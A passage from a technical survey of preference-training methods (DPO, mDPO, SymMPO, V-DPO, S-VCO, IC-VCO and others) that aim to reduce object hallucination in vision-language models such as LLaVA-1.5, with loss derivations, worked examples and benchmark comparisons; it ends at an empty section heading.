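In both experiments, the outside responses were reference answers, and training on them produced 70% and 77% of the improvement that the model's own responses did. When Nam and Jeong had stronger models write both responses, training produced between 43% and 65% as much improvement as the model's own responses. In RLAIF-V's comparison, human-corrected responses produced about two-thirds as much improvement as sampled responses. LLaVA-1.5 can learn from responses it would not have written, but it learns less from them than from its own.

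The gap can be wider on other kinds of error. In a 2025 experiment by Yu and colleagues, training on reference answers lowered the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 50% to 48%, while training on the model's own answers lowered it to 34%. They used a classifier to pick the preferred samples from five answers per prompt and dropped prompts where all five were accurate or all five contained hallucinations.

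RLHF-V is further evidence against the strict claim. Its 1,400 human corrections helped cut Muffin's object errors sharply, without a supervised step to make the corrected responses more likely first. The corrections changed only a few segments, so most of each preferred response was probably still text that Muffin was likely to produce. The same data helped LLaVA-1.5 much less, as one would expect from the argument, since other models wrote the text.

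### Giving unlikely words more weight

Another remedy keeps the same pairs but changes how the loss treats individual tokens. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) identifies accurate words that the model fails to ground in the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues add noise to the image and find the token the model would then choose. If the model still scores that token above the correct one when given the clear image, it is probably relying on word associations.

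For the bicycle photo, the preferred response contains "one parked car", but the model might choose "two" from the noisy image and still favor "two" with the clear image. The method gives "one" a larger weight λ, from 1 to 1.3 for the 7B model, if it is among the 40% of tokens whose scores depend least on the image. In the rejected response, the method uses weights between 0.7 and 1 to reduce the penalty on some tokens that do depend on the image, to avoid damaging what the model already recognizes.

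Each token contributes λ log p − log p₀ to the loss instead of log p − log p₀. In the formula for the best model, this replaces the reference probability p₀ with p₀^(1/λ). At λ = 1.3, a probability of 0.01 counts as 0.029 and one of 0.5 counts as 0.59, so the reference model suppresses rare tokens less. The larger λ also weakens the effect of the reward, so only tokens rare enough under the reference model gain overall.

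The benefit for LLaVA-1.5-7B depended on the source of the pairs.

| Training data | Loss | AMBER, responses with a wrong object | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V (corrected responses) | Ordinary DPO | 22.9% | 60% |
| RLHF-V (corrected responses) | Weighted by uncertainty | 17.4% | 48% |
| RLAIF-V (sampled responses) | Ordinary DPO | 13.4% | 38% |
| RLAIF-V (sampled responses) | Weighted by uncertainty | 12.5% | 37% |

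The weighting cut AMBER errors by 24% when training on the corrected pairs and by 7% when training on the sampled ones. This fits the idea that corrected pairs contain more words to which the reference model assigns low probability. Nearly all of the gain on the corrected pairs came from the preferred responses, since weighting those alone gave 17.1% on AMBER. Even with the weighting, training on the corrected pairs did not match ordinary DPO on the sampled pairs, but there were about three times as many sampled pairs.

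The team chose the maximum weight using the same benchmarks, although every setting they tried beat ordinary DPO. They did not report coverage, and some of the improvement may come from the model being more cautious. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, the share of AMBER descriptions with a wrong object fell from 44.4% to 14.7%, but accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%. The team attributes such losses to the trained model answering "yes" less often.

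## Preference training that ignores the image

In some preference pairs, including POVID's, the wording alone can reveal which response is preferred. DPO can then lower its loss on those pairs without using the image.

### How wording alone can lower the loss

Write the input x as an image m and a prompt q. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference for y⁺ over y⁻ into two parts:

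log p(y⁺|m, q) − log p(y⁻|m, q) = T + V,

T = log p(y⁺|q) − log p(y⁻|q),

V = log[p(y⁺|m, q)/p(y⁺|q)] − log[p(y⁻|m, q)/p(y⁻|q)].

T is the model's preference given the prompt alone, and V is what the image adds. The DPO margin is the change in T + V since the start of training, so a gain in T lowers the loss as much as the same gain in V. At β = 0.1, a margin of 10 gives a loss of 0.313 whether it comes entirely from T or entirely from V.

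The data determine whether T or V is easier to raise. If most rejected captions end with an invented clause, the model can raise T by making such clauses less likely for any photo. Counting is harder to learn this way. If "one parked car" is right for half the photos and "two parked cars" for the other half, wording alone doesn't distinguish the preferred response, and the loss falls only if V grows.

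A pair also affects the model less as its margin grows, so once a wording rule has produced a large margin, the model can learn little about the image from that pair.

Public preference data contain many such clues. Li and colleagues tested reward models on VLFeedback, the set of response pairs that GPT-4V rated for Silkie. A model trained and tested without images picked the preferred response 85.4% of the time, against 87.1% for one with images. A model trained with images but tested without them still reached 82.5%. On pairs from other datasets, the ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate where a text-only model chose wrongly than where it chose correctly. Some of that gap is expected, because pairs that are hard for one model are often hard for another.

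### The no-image experiment

*mDPO* tested whether DPO needs the images in its training data. It trained one copy of Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 of the Silkie pairs, and another copy on the same pairs with every image removed. The copy trained without images scored about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. The paper calls this problem unconditional preference, because the model learns to prefer a response whatever the image shows.

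On these pairs, DPO's gain did not depend on the images, but the gain was small. DPO with images raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6. Questions about the environment of a scene added 0.25 points to the average, more than the whole gain, while scores on attributes and comparisons fell. The two copies may have matched because neither learned much. The test also covers one small model, one dataset whose responses came from 12 other models, and 96 questions scored by a judge that does not see the images.

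The experiment also does not show that the trained model ignores the image when it answers. Testing that would require asking the same trained model the questions with and without their images. *mDPO* supports the claim with examples, such as a DPO-trained Bunny model accepting a question's false description of the image.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a fuller comparison using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, with three runs for each type of training input, and tested every version with and without images. The untrained model answered 17.5% of the problems correctly with images and 6.8% without.

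| Input alongside each question in training | Gain with images at test | Gain without images at test |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Text derived from the image | 17.1 points | 3.7 points |
| No image | 13.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Plain gray image | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |

Training without visual information produced 52% to 57% of the gain from real images. For a 7B model, training on gray images produced 78% of that gain. Most of these gains disappeared when the test images were removed, so the models still used images to answer. Bunny could likewise have relied on images at test without learning anything from its training images. Better formatting does not explain the gains, because they were similar on problems where the untrained model already gave a readable answer.

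### The image loss and the anchor

The method mDPO keeps the DPO loss and adds two terms with equal weight. R(y|x) is again the log ratio log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)], and x′ is the same prompt with a cropped copy of the image. The added losses are

image loss = −log σ( β · R(y⁺|x) − β · R(y⁺|x′) ),

anchor loss = −log σ( β · R(y⁺|x) − δ ),

with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.

The image loss compares two images for the same response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car" by 2 given the full photo. If training has only made this wording more likely regardless of the image, the log-probability also rises by 2 given the cropped photo, and the image loss stays at its starting value of 0.693. If the log-probability instead falls by 4 given the cropped photo, the difference between the two changes is 6 and the loss drops to 0.437.

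The paper describes "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the original image but doesn't make clear whether the crop keeps or removes that share. It says the result "contains insufficient visual information", which fits a crop that keeps less than 20%, but it also describes these images as having parts erased. With crops of 0–20%, 27.0% of Bunny's Object HalBench responses had a wrong object, compared with 33.7% with crops of 20–50% and 40.7% when an unrelated image replaced the crop. The team attributes the last result to unrelated images being too easy to reject.

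Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that a model trained to reject cropped images can also learn to lower the response's probability whenever an image looks damaged, without learning which details support the words. The β log Z(x) terms also no longer cancel when two inputs are compared, a problem that some later objectives try to fix.

The anchor addresses the weakness in the worked example, where ordinary DPO gives the same loss whether the preferred response becomes more or less probable.

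| State of the model | Log ratio, preferred | Log ratio, rejected | DPO loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Preferred response gains | +2 | −8 | 0.313 | 0.598 |
| Both responses lose | −3 | −13 | 0.313 | 0.854 |

The anchor makes the second row better than the third, but it does not rule out the third, whose two losses add up to 1.17, below the 1.39 at the start of training. The paper describes the anchor as "forcing" the reward of the preferred response to be positive, but with β = 0.1 the anchor is fairly weak. Adding an anchor that lowers the reward of the rejected response changed little. Bunny's MMHal-Bench score went from 2.96 to 2.98, and its Object HalBench rate from 27.0% to 29.3%.

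### Results on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5

*mDPO* trained both models on the same 10,000 pairs and used the same settings for DPO and mDPO. The Object HalBench and AMBER error rates below are shares of responses that contain a wrong object.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
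| Bunny-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

mDPO's gains over DPO on Bunny are large. People who compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench preferred DPO's to mDPO's in only 11% of cases. About half of mDPO's lead in the MMHal-Bench score comes from the 12 questions with a false premise, such as asking about the collar of a dog that is not there. Bunny averaged 1.50 on these questions with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. A model that simply rejected premises more readily would also improve on them, but that would not explain why Bunny's counting score rose from 2.50 to 3.50.

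Bunny also named fewer of the objects in AMBER's images, with coverage falling from 75.6% to 67.4%. *mDPO* calls the decrease minor, but it amounts to about one in nine of the objects Bunny used to name and probably explains some of the fall in responses with a wrong object. The share of mentioned objects that were wrong also halved, from 9.8% to 4.9%. This suggests that Bunny did more than name fewer objects, although dropping the least certain objects would lower that share too. The evidence is clearer for LLaVA-1.5, whose coverage rose slightly after mDPO while its share of wrong objects fell from 7.4% to 4.4%.

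Plain DPO apparently made LLaVA-1.5 worse at answering questions and slightly better at describing images. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 57% to 65%, a difference of seven or eight answers out of 96. Its descriptions had fewer wrong objects on Object HalBench and higher coverage on AMBER.

When Wu and colleagues ran both methods on a similar sample of VLFeedback, DPO again raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 57% to 65%. mDPO left the rate at 57%, although the score rose from 2.16 to 2.39. On LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, a newer model, the rate was 46% before training, 48% after DPO and 42% after mDPO. Plain DPO therefore failed on this data again, but the size of mDPO's benefit depends on the model.

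On Bunny, the *mDPO* team also tested each added loss alone.

| Losses | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses with a wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image loss | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image loss helps more than the anchor, as one would expect if ignoring the image were the main problem. Together they raise the score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. One possible reason is that the image loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on a difference, so it can fall even when the response becomes less likely with both images, as long as the drop is larger with the cropped one. The anchor counteracts this drop in likelihood.

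Adding an image loss does not always help. *AdaViP* (2025) reports that giving image preferences and response preferences equal weight cut accuracy to 51.8%, a drop of more than 20% from DPO alone. Its rejected images are produced differently from mDPO's, so the result does not directly contradict mDPO's.

### Reliance on the image before and after training

If DPO taught models to ignore images, their reliance on the image should fall during training. The available measurements do not show this clearly.

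Some of the neglect exists before preference training begins. Wu and colleagues measured an untrained model's perplexity on 1,000 captions. Perplexity is higher when the model finds a text less probable. It was lowest with no image and highest with the matching image, the reverse of what one would expect. Perplexity is an imprecise measure here because many words in a caption do not depend on the image.

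Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal representations of 200 samples, some of them original images and others copies with important parts hidden. The two groups largely overlapped both before and after DPO, so DPO neither caused nor fixed the model's insensitivity to the hidden parts. The overlap may also be partly a result of the test. The masks in their training data cover only 9% of each image, and if these copies had similar masks, most of the input was unchanged.

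Preference training can also increase a model's attention to the image, meaning the weight it gives the image as it writes. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) reports that the total attention LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to the image on MMHal-Bench rose from 0.14 to 0.17 after training with rewards for words tied to the image. The paper also includes hallucinated answers with high attention to the image, so high attention does not prove that the model saw the image accurately.

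In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-2B on preference pairs whose prompts included an accurate caption, then measured how much the DPO margin changed when they removed the caption but kept the image. On 2,000 training examples, the change was usually close to zero. They conclude that DPO makes little use of context, and point out that its loss can reach zero without any contribution from the caption.

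That is weaker evidence about images than it may seem, because the image already contains what the caption describes, and a model that reads the image well could lose little without the caption. The margin also measures change from the reference model, so a value near zero means that DPO left the model's use of the caption roughly unchanged, whether that use was good or bad. Captions did help in training. Wrong objects appeared in 16.1% of the untrained model's Object HalBench responses, 6.0% after DPO without captions and 2.5% after DPO with them.

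### Whether the loss or the data is at fault

The DPO loss does not require a model to use the image, but the training data can make it do so. Ordinary DPO on RLAIF-V's sampled pairs sharply reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations without any image loss. Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO on their own pairs, whose responses describe two similar images that differ in one detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. This lowered the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 57% to 53% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 46% to 38% for LLaVA-Next-Interleave. Training the same two models on VLFeedback raised their rates.

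Ye and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments give the most direct evidence that data can close the gap. They built plots of labeled points and asked questions about them, such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point was. They paired each plot with another that had the same question. In many pairs, moving one point changed the answer, so a guess from the text could not be right for both. A 7B model's accuracy on plots more crowded than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a comparison after 30 training steps, copies trained on gray images barely improved, even when tested on the real plots.

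## Training objectives that compare images as well as responses

One way to make a model use the image is to train it on preference pairs whose wording cannot reveal the answer. Another is to change the loss. mDPO trains the model to raise a response's probability more with the full photo than with a cropped one. One step in the derivation of DPO does not hold for this comparison. Later objectives differ in whether they fix that step and in how they make the second image.

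### The term that does not cancel

Ordinary DPO compares two responses to one input, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and drops out. An image loss compares one response y under two inputs, x and x′, which share a prompt but have different images. With R(y|x) again standing for the log ratio, the difference in reward is

r(x, y) − r(x′, y) = β · R(y|x) − β · R(y|x′) + c,

c = β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′).

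In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that mDPO and similar methods drop c without justification.

The toy question about parked cars shows the size of the error. Suppose the reference model ignores the photo and answers "one" with probability 0.40 and "two" with probability 0.60. The first photo has one car, so "one" earns a reward of 0.1 and "two" earns 0. The second photo has two cars, and the rewards swap. "One" should therefore score 0.1 higher with the first photo than with the second. At β = 0.1, the optimal model's log ratios alone give a gap of 0.119, and adding c = −0.019 corrects it to 0.1.

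The value of c depends on the reward and the reference model, so it stays fixed during training. It changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction. At the start of training, an image loss without c gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With c = 1 the weight would be 0.27, and with c = −1 it would be 0.73.

The reply to this objection is that preference pairs determine rewards only up to a constant for each input, so one can shift the rewards for each image until Z equals 1 everywhere, which makes c zero. An image loss without c is consistent with the shifted rewards, but it still assumes, with no evidence from labelers, that these are the right rewards for comparing two images.

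### SymMPO and similar photos

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only responses that share an image. Their method, SymMPO (symmetric multimodal preference optimization), takes two similar photos and a preferred response for each. Each photo's response serves as the rejected response for the other. If x and x′ are the two inputs and y and y′ their preferred responses, the symmetric loss is

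L = −log σ( β · R(y|x) − β · R(y′|x) ) − log σ( β · R(y′|x′) − β · R(y|x′) ).

Z cancels in both halves of the loss. The loss also discourages the model from learning from wording alone. Suppose one photo shows one parked car and the other shows two, and training raises the margin for "one parked car" over "two parked cars" by 10 regardless of the photo. At β = 0.1, the loss on the first photo falls from 0.693 to 0.313, but the loss on the second rises from 0.693 to 1.313, so the total goes up.

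A margin regularizer adds the squared difference between the two margins:

[ (R(y|x) − R(y′|x)) − (R(y′|x′) − R(y|x′)) ]².

The penalty is meant to make preferences equally strong for near-identical photos. If the margins are 10 and 4, the penalty is 36, but its weight of 0.0001 reduces that to 0.0036. The full objective also includes ordinary DPO and an anchor for each preferred response.

The second photo is the nearest neighbor of the first in the training set, as measured by CLIP. An open model captions each photo, and a text model, DeepSeek-V3, uses the caption to sort the claims in LLaVA's responses and to write accurate and inaccurate versions. The two photos are not always similar. In one published pair, one photo shows a rocky outcrop among green trees and the other shows a fallen log in an autumn forest, so almost every phrase in the two descriptions differs.

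Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 21,400 image-prompt pairs and removed each part of the loss in turn.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses with a wrong object | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |
| SymMPO without the symmetric loss | 18.1% | 50.0% | 81.7% |
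| SymMPO without the margin regularizer | 21.1% | 54.2% | 82.0% |
| SymMPO without the anchors | 21.6% | 59.4% | 79.5% |

SymMPO did better than DPO on questions and worse on descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect that their captions miss fine details and add noise to the training pairs. But DPO learned from the same data, so the captions alone cannot explain why SymMPO's extra losses made descriptions worse. The symmetric loss accounts for a gain of seven of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers. Removing the anchors, which mDPO also has, loses 16.

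### V-DPO and the answer without an image

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, change the goal from which DPO follows. Their method, vision-guided DPO, adds a bonus to the penalized objective. With m for the image and q for the prompt, the goal is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL( p(y|m, q) ‖ p₀(y|m, q) ) + α · KL( p(y|m, q) ‖ p(y|q) ),

where p(y|q) is the model's probability for a response when zeros replace the image. The last term grows as the model's answers with the image move away from its answers without it. It takes no account of whether the change is accurate, so the reward has to supply that.

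The loss keeps the form of DPO but replaces each log ratio with

log[p(y|m, q)/p₀(y|m, q)] − (α/β) · log[p(y|m, q)/p(y|q)].

The subtracted part is what the image adds to the response's probability. The margin therefore counts a gain in T (the preference from the prompt alone) in full and discounts a gain in V (what the image adds). With α/β = 0.25, a gain of 10 counts as 10 in T and 7.5 in V. At β = 0.1 the losses are 0.313 and 0.387, so a pair that the model has learned through the image keeps affecting training for longer. However, Xie and colleagues block updates through the subtracted part to keep the no-image probabilities stable, so the loss mostly changes the weight of each pair and does little to favor V over T within a pair.

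To create the contrast images, a vision-language model describes a photo and gives the position of each object, and ChatGPT proposes an unlikely replacement for one of them. In one example, a couple cuts a pile of rocks instead of a cake. An image generator redraws that region, and CLIP filters out edits that do not match their description. Some of the 5,000 pairs compare two answers for the edited photo, such as "a pile of rocks" and "a cake". Others compare the same answer for the edited and original photos, so c does not cancel.

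The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an equal amount of RLHF-V data for comparison.

| Training data | Loss | AMBER, responses with a wrong object | AMBER coverage | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.4% | 51.0% | 86.0 |
| Edited photos | DPO | 33.6% | 50.2% | 86.4 |
| Edited photos | V-DPO | 30.8% | 49.1% | 86.9 |
| RLHF-V | DPO | 27.3% | 49.7% | 87.1 |
| RLHF-V | V-DPO | 27.3% | 49.7% | 87.2 |

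V-DPO's new loss made almost no difference when training on RLHF-V's data. On the edited photos, it lowered error by 2.8 points and coverage by 1.1 points. The edited photos helped more on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and for answers drawn from general knowledge instead of the image. The strict score, which requires a question to be answered correctly for every image paired with it, rose from 13.2% to 22.2% with V-DPO. Ordinary DPO on the same photos reached 22.0%, so nearly all of that gain came from the data.

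### S-VCO and minimal contrasts

The method of Wu and colleagues, S-VCO (symmetrical visual contrastive optimization), compares each image with no image at all. It has two losses for a response y that matches image m and contradicts image m′:

attend loss = −log σ( β₁ · R(y|m, q) − β₁ · R(y|q) )

reject loss = −log σ( β₂ · R(y|q) − β₂ · R(y|m′, q) ).

Suppose y is "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car" and m′ is a copy of the photo with a second car added. If training raises the log-probability of y by 2 with either photo and with none, both losses stay at 0.693. If it rises by 4 with the original photo, stays the same without a photo and falls by 6 with the edited one, the losses drop to 0.513 and 0.437 at β₁ = β₂ = 0.1. The method then swaps the roles, so that the edited photo becomes the right one for "two parked cars". As a result, a model gains nothing overall by assigning lower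 probability to responses whenever the photo is edited. Each loss still compares different inputs, so a leftover term remains in both.

The training set, MVC, has more than 11,000 pairs of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. The pairs come from two existing collections, and most of the altered images are synthetic. A filter keeps only pairs whose similarity is above 0.7 under a CLIP-style encoder and below 0.5 under DINOv2, a network trained on images alone. The encoders in vision-language models tend to confuse such pairs. GPT-4o then turns the captions into questions and answers.

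Wu and colleagues report that S-VCO reduces hallucination by up to 22% relative to the untrained model. It also raised LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B's scores by about 10% on general tests and 4% on vision-centered ones. Their main comparison trains DPO and mDPO on a different dataset, VLFeedback, so it does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the training pairs. Ordinary DPO on MVC, the dataset used for S-VCO, cut LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by about 17% in relative terms, so the pairs may account for much of S-VCO's gain.

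### IC-VCO and two images in one prompt

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, put both images into the same input. Their method, IC-VCO (in-context visual contrastive optimization), adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image" and varies the order at random. For the bicycle photo and its copy with a second car, the preferred response is "one parked car" when the instruction points to the original and "two parked cars" when it points to the copy. If M is the pair of images and q̂ the extended prompt, the loss is

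L = −log σ( β · R(y|M, q̂) − β · R(y′|M, q̂) ).

Both responses share M and q̂, so Z cancels, yet the model can compare the images directly.

Users normally supply one image, so Deng and colleagues also train on single images with ordinary DPO. They add a loss that transfers what the model learns from two images to the one-image case. DPO gives a probability that the preferred response wins, σ(β · margin), and the loss moves the one-image probability toward the two-image probability. It applies only when the two-image probability is above 50% and higher than the one-image probability. For example, if the two-image probability is 80% and the one-image probability is 60%, the loss raises the one-image probability.

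The contrast images are edits of the original photo. A vision-language model plans a change, an image editor makes it, and the first model checks the result. In most cases the edit makes the hallucinated detail true, for example by adding the second car, so the two captions differ only in the detail that changed in the photo. Of 21,400 starting examples, 19,453 remained. The mean CLIP similarity between the two images was 94.7, compared with 72.9 for images generated from text. Some edits leave the original caption true but incomplete. If the editor adds a dog, for example, "A man rides a bicycle past one parked car" is still true.

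Deng and colleagues trained two 7B models with each method on generated and on edited images. Every method began with a supervised step like the one in OPA-DPO. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
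| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO, without its ordinary DPO loss | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

The untrained models scored 59.14 and 62.46. IC-VCO came first in every column, but its lead on LLaVA-OneVision was half a point or less. Its accuracy on AMBER's relation questions fell from 74.5% to 70.5% on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, perhaps because only 828 of the edits changed a relation. The AMBER scores come from yes-or-no questions, and the comparison doesn't measure free-form descriptions or coverage.

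### How much the leftover term matters

Deng and colleagues could not estimate c directly, so they compared ordinary DPO with a loss that has the mismatch. The mismatched loss scored 1.97 points lower on generated images and 0.56 lower on edited ones. The two losses differ in more than c, because the mismatched loss compares images while DPO compares responses.

The results in the table do not follow the theory closely. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, mDPO, which leaves c out, scored within 0.15 points of SymMPO, in which Z cancels. The anchor seems to matter more. Removing it lowered IC-VCO's score from 63.35 to 61.15, which is below mDPO and a larger drop than removing any other part caused. The SymMPO ablation also supports this.

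*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) extends the mismatched comparison to a list of images. It hides the main object in five steps, from fully visible to fully covered, and trains the model to make the preferred response less probable at each step. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of Object HalBench responses with a wrong object was 49.7% before training, 42.3% after DPO and 24.3% after LPOI. AMBER coverage rose slightly, from 49.8% to 51.9%. The ranking is debatable, since a good model should still report a car that is half hidden.

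### C²-DPO and the value of a caption

Ko and colleagues measured the effect of removing captions with a quantity they call the contextual preference gain. It is D(x) − D(x′), where x is an input with an auxiliary caption, x′ is the same input without the caption, and D is the DPO margin times β. Each margin compares two responses to the same input, so the partition function Z cancels within each margin.

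The image stays in place, so the gain does not directly measure whether the model uses it. Models with a higher gain had lower hallucination rates. The near-zero values found for DPO also appeared after training with SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages over tokens, and with RDPO, which adds a correction for length.

C²-DPO (context-calibrated DPO) trains on the gain directly:

L = −log σ(D(x)) − λ₁ · log σ(D(x) − D(x′)) − λ₂ · log σ(D(x′)).

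The first term is ordinary DPO with the caption, the second raises the gain, and the third keeps the right preference when the caption is missing. The third term is meant to stop the model from raising the gain by getting worse without the caption, but it only partly does. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.3, the weights for Qwen2-VL-2B, the loss is 0.754 if D is 1 both with and without the caption. If D stays at 1 with the caption but falls to 0.2 without it, the loss drops to 0.678. The objective can thus reward a weaker preference when the model has an image but no caption, as it does for most users.

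On Qwen2-VL-2B, the share of Object HalBench responses with a wrong object still fell, from 2.5% for DPO with the same captions to 1.6%. This is the 36% relative cut in the abstract, and it amounts to about three responses in 300. The main text also reports a 60% cut at the object level, but a fall from 1.6% to 1.0% is a 38% cut. Adding either new term alone raised the rate above the baseline, to 3.3% and 3.5%, so the gain depends on having both. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate fell from 5.9% to 4.8%.

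Ko and colleagues also tested image use more directly with a version in which x′ keeps the caption but not the image. Object HalBench errors again fell to 1.6%, but 18.2% of AMBER descriptions had a wrong object, compared with 17.5% for the baseline and 16.1% when x′ omitted the caption. They argue that removing the image leaves a poor comparison because the image is the main evidence for a response.

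### P²-DPO and failures of perception

In P²-DPO (perceptual processing DPO), Zhang and colleagues alter images when making the training data but use the unaltered images in the preference comparison. They target cases where the model attends to the right part of the image but answers incorrectly, and cases where slight noise in the image changes its answer.

For the first failure, the method finds the region that receives the most attention and crops it. The model answers once with the crop added to the photo, which gives the preferred response, and once with that region partly erased, which gives the rejected one. For the bicycle photo, the crop might show the parked car up close. For the second failure, the rejected response comes from a noisy photo. The preferred one comes from the clean photo, with each token chosen by the score

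(1 + λ) · clean score − λ · noisy score,

among tokens that the clean photo makes plausible. Suppose the clean photo gives "one" a score of 2.0 and "two" 2.2, while the noisy photo gives them 1.0 and 2.4. At λ = 1 the combined scores are 3.0 and 2.0, so the model writes "one". Filters then remove pairs that read badly or whose two responses differ too much or too little in probability.

Zhang and colleagues argue that preference pairs made by editing text give a weak training signal to the model's vision components, because both responses rely on similar visual evidence and their updates cancel. They support this with propositions they describe as partly heuristic. The claim fits poorly with the results of RLAIF-V, which sharply reduced hallucination using pairs of sampled responses to the same unaltered image.

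No labeler checks which response is right. A model can answer correctly from a noisy photo, and training on the pair then teaches it to avoid a true statement, as happened in one of the APASI experiments. Zhang and colleagues report better results than methods that use human feedback. They also report gains on degraded images and on regions that the model attends to.

### What each method assumes about the image

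| Method | What the loss compares | Does Z cancel? | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymMPO | Two responses, under each of two similar photos | Yes | Each photo's correct response is wrong for the other |
| V-DPO | Two responses, or one response under two photos | Only for two responses | Moving away from the no-image answer improves grounding |
| S-VCO | One response under a right image, none and a wrong one | No | The altered image really contradicts the response |
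| IC-VCO | Two responses, with both images in the prompt | Yes | Skill at comparing two images carries over to one |
| C²-DPO | Margins with and without a caption | Yes | Learning to use captions also improves use of the image |
| P²-DPO | Two responses to the original photo | Yes | A clearer view gives a more accurate answer |

SymMPO's assumption, that a response that is right for one image is wrong for the other, is the easiest to violate with retrieved photos. If two photos both show a family at dinner, "a family is sharing a meal" is right for each, but the loss still treats it as wrong for one of them.

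There is evidence that some of these methods increase reliance on the image as well as reduce hallucination. Wu and colleagues ranked benchmarks by how much the untrained model's score fell without images. S-VCO's gains were largest on the benchmarks that needed images most, and it lost a little on ScienceQA, where images add only about 4%. The ranking describes the model before training, though, so it doesn't directly show that the trained model relies more on images. IC-VCO raised LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, from 45.1 to 49.4, while the other methods trained on the same edited images scored between 44.7 and 45.7. Practice with two-image prompts may explain part of that rise, since some BLINK questions show several images.

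The most direct evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who measured how much preference training widened the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated responses. The gap grew by 18.5 with the image and by 7.6 without it, so about 60% of the gain came from the image and the rest from wording. Determining how much of that 60% is due to visual guidance would require the same measurement on a model trained with ordinary DPO. DPO and V-DPO score almost the same on RLHF-V's data, which suggests that the difference could be small.

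## Gains on newer models and in released systems

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, but papers from 2026 still report their main results on it. Nam and Jeong used the 7B and 13B versions to compare ViPSy directly with earlier methods. Before preference training, 44.6% of the 13B version's Object HalBench responses mentioned a wrong object. The three best methods lowered that share to between 2.6% and 5.0%, or 8 to 15 responses out of 300, so a new method has little left to improve.

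Newer models start with fewer of these errors. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a wrong object in 13.7% of responses from the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model Alibaba released that year, and in 11.3% of those from the similar-sized InternVL3.

Preference training on newer models has had mixed results. DPO or a variant of it sharply reduced object errors in Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B became less accurate on yes-or-no questions. The *MM-RLHF* training did not lower LLaVA-OneVision-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench.

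### Four methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B

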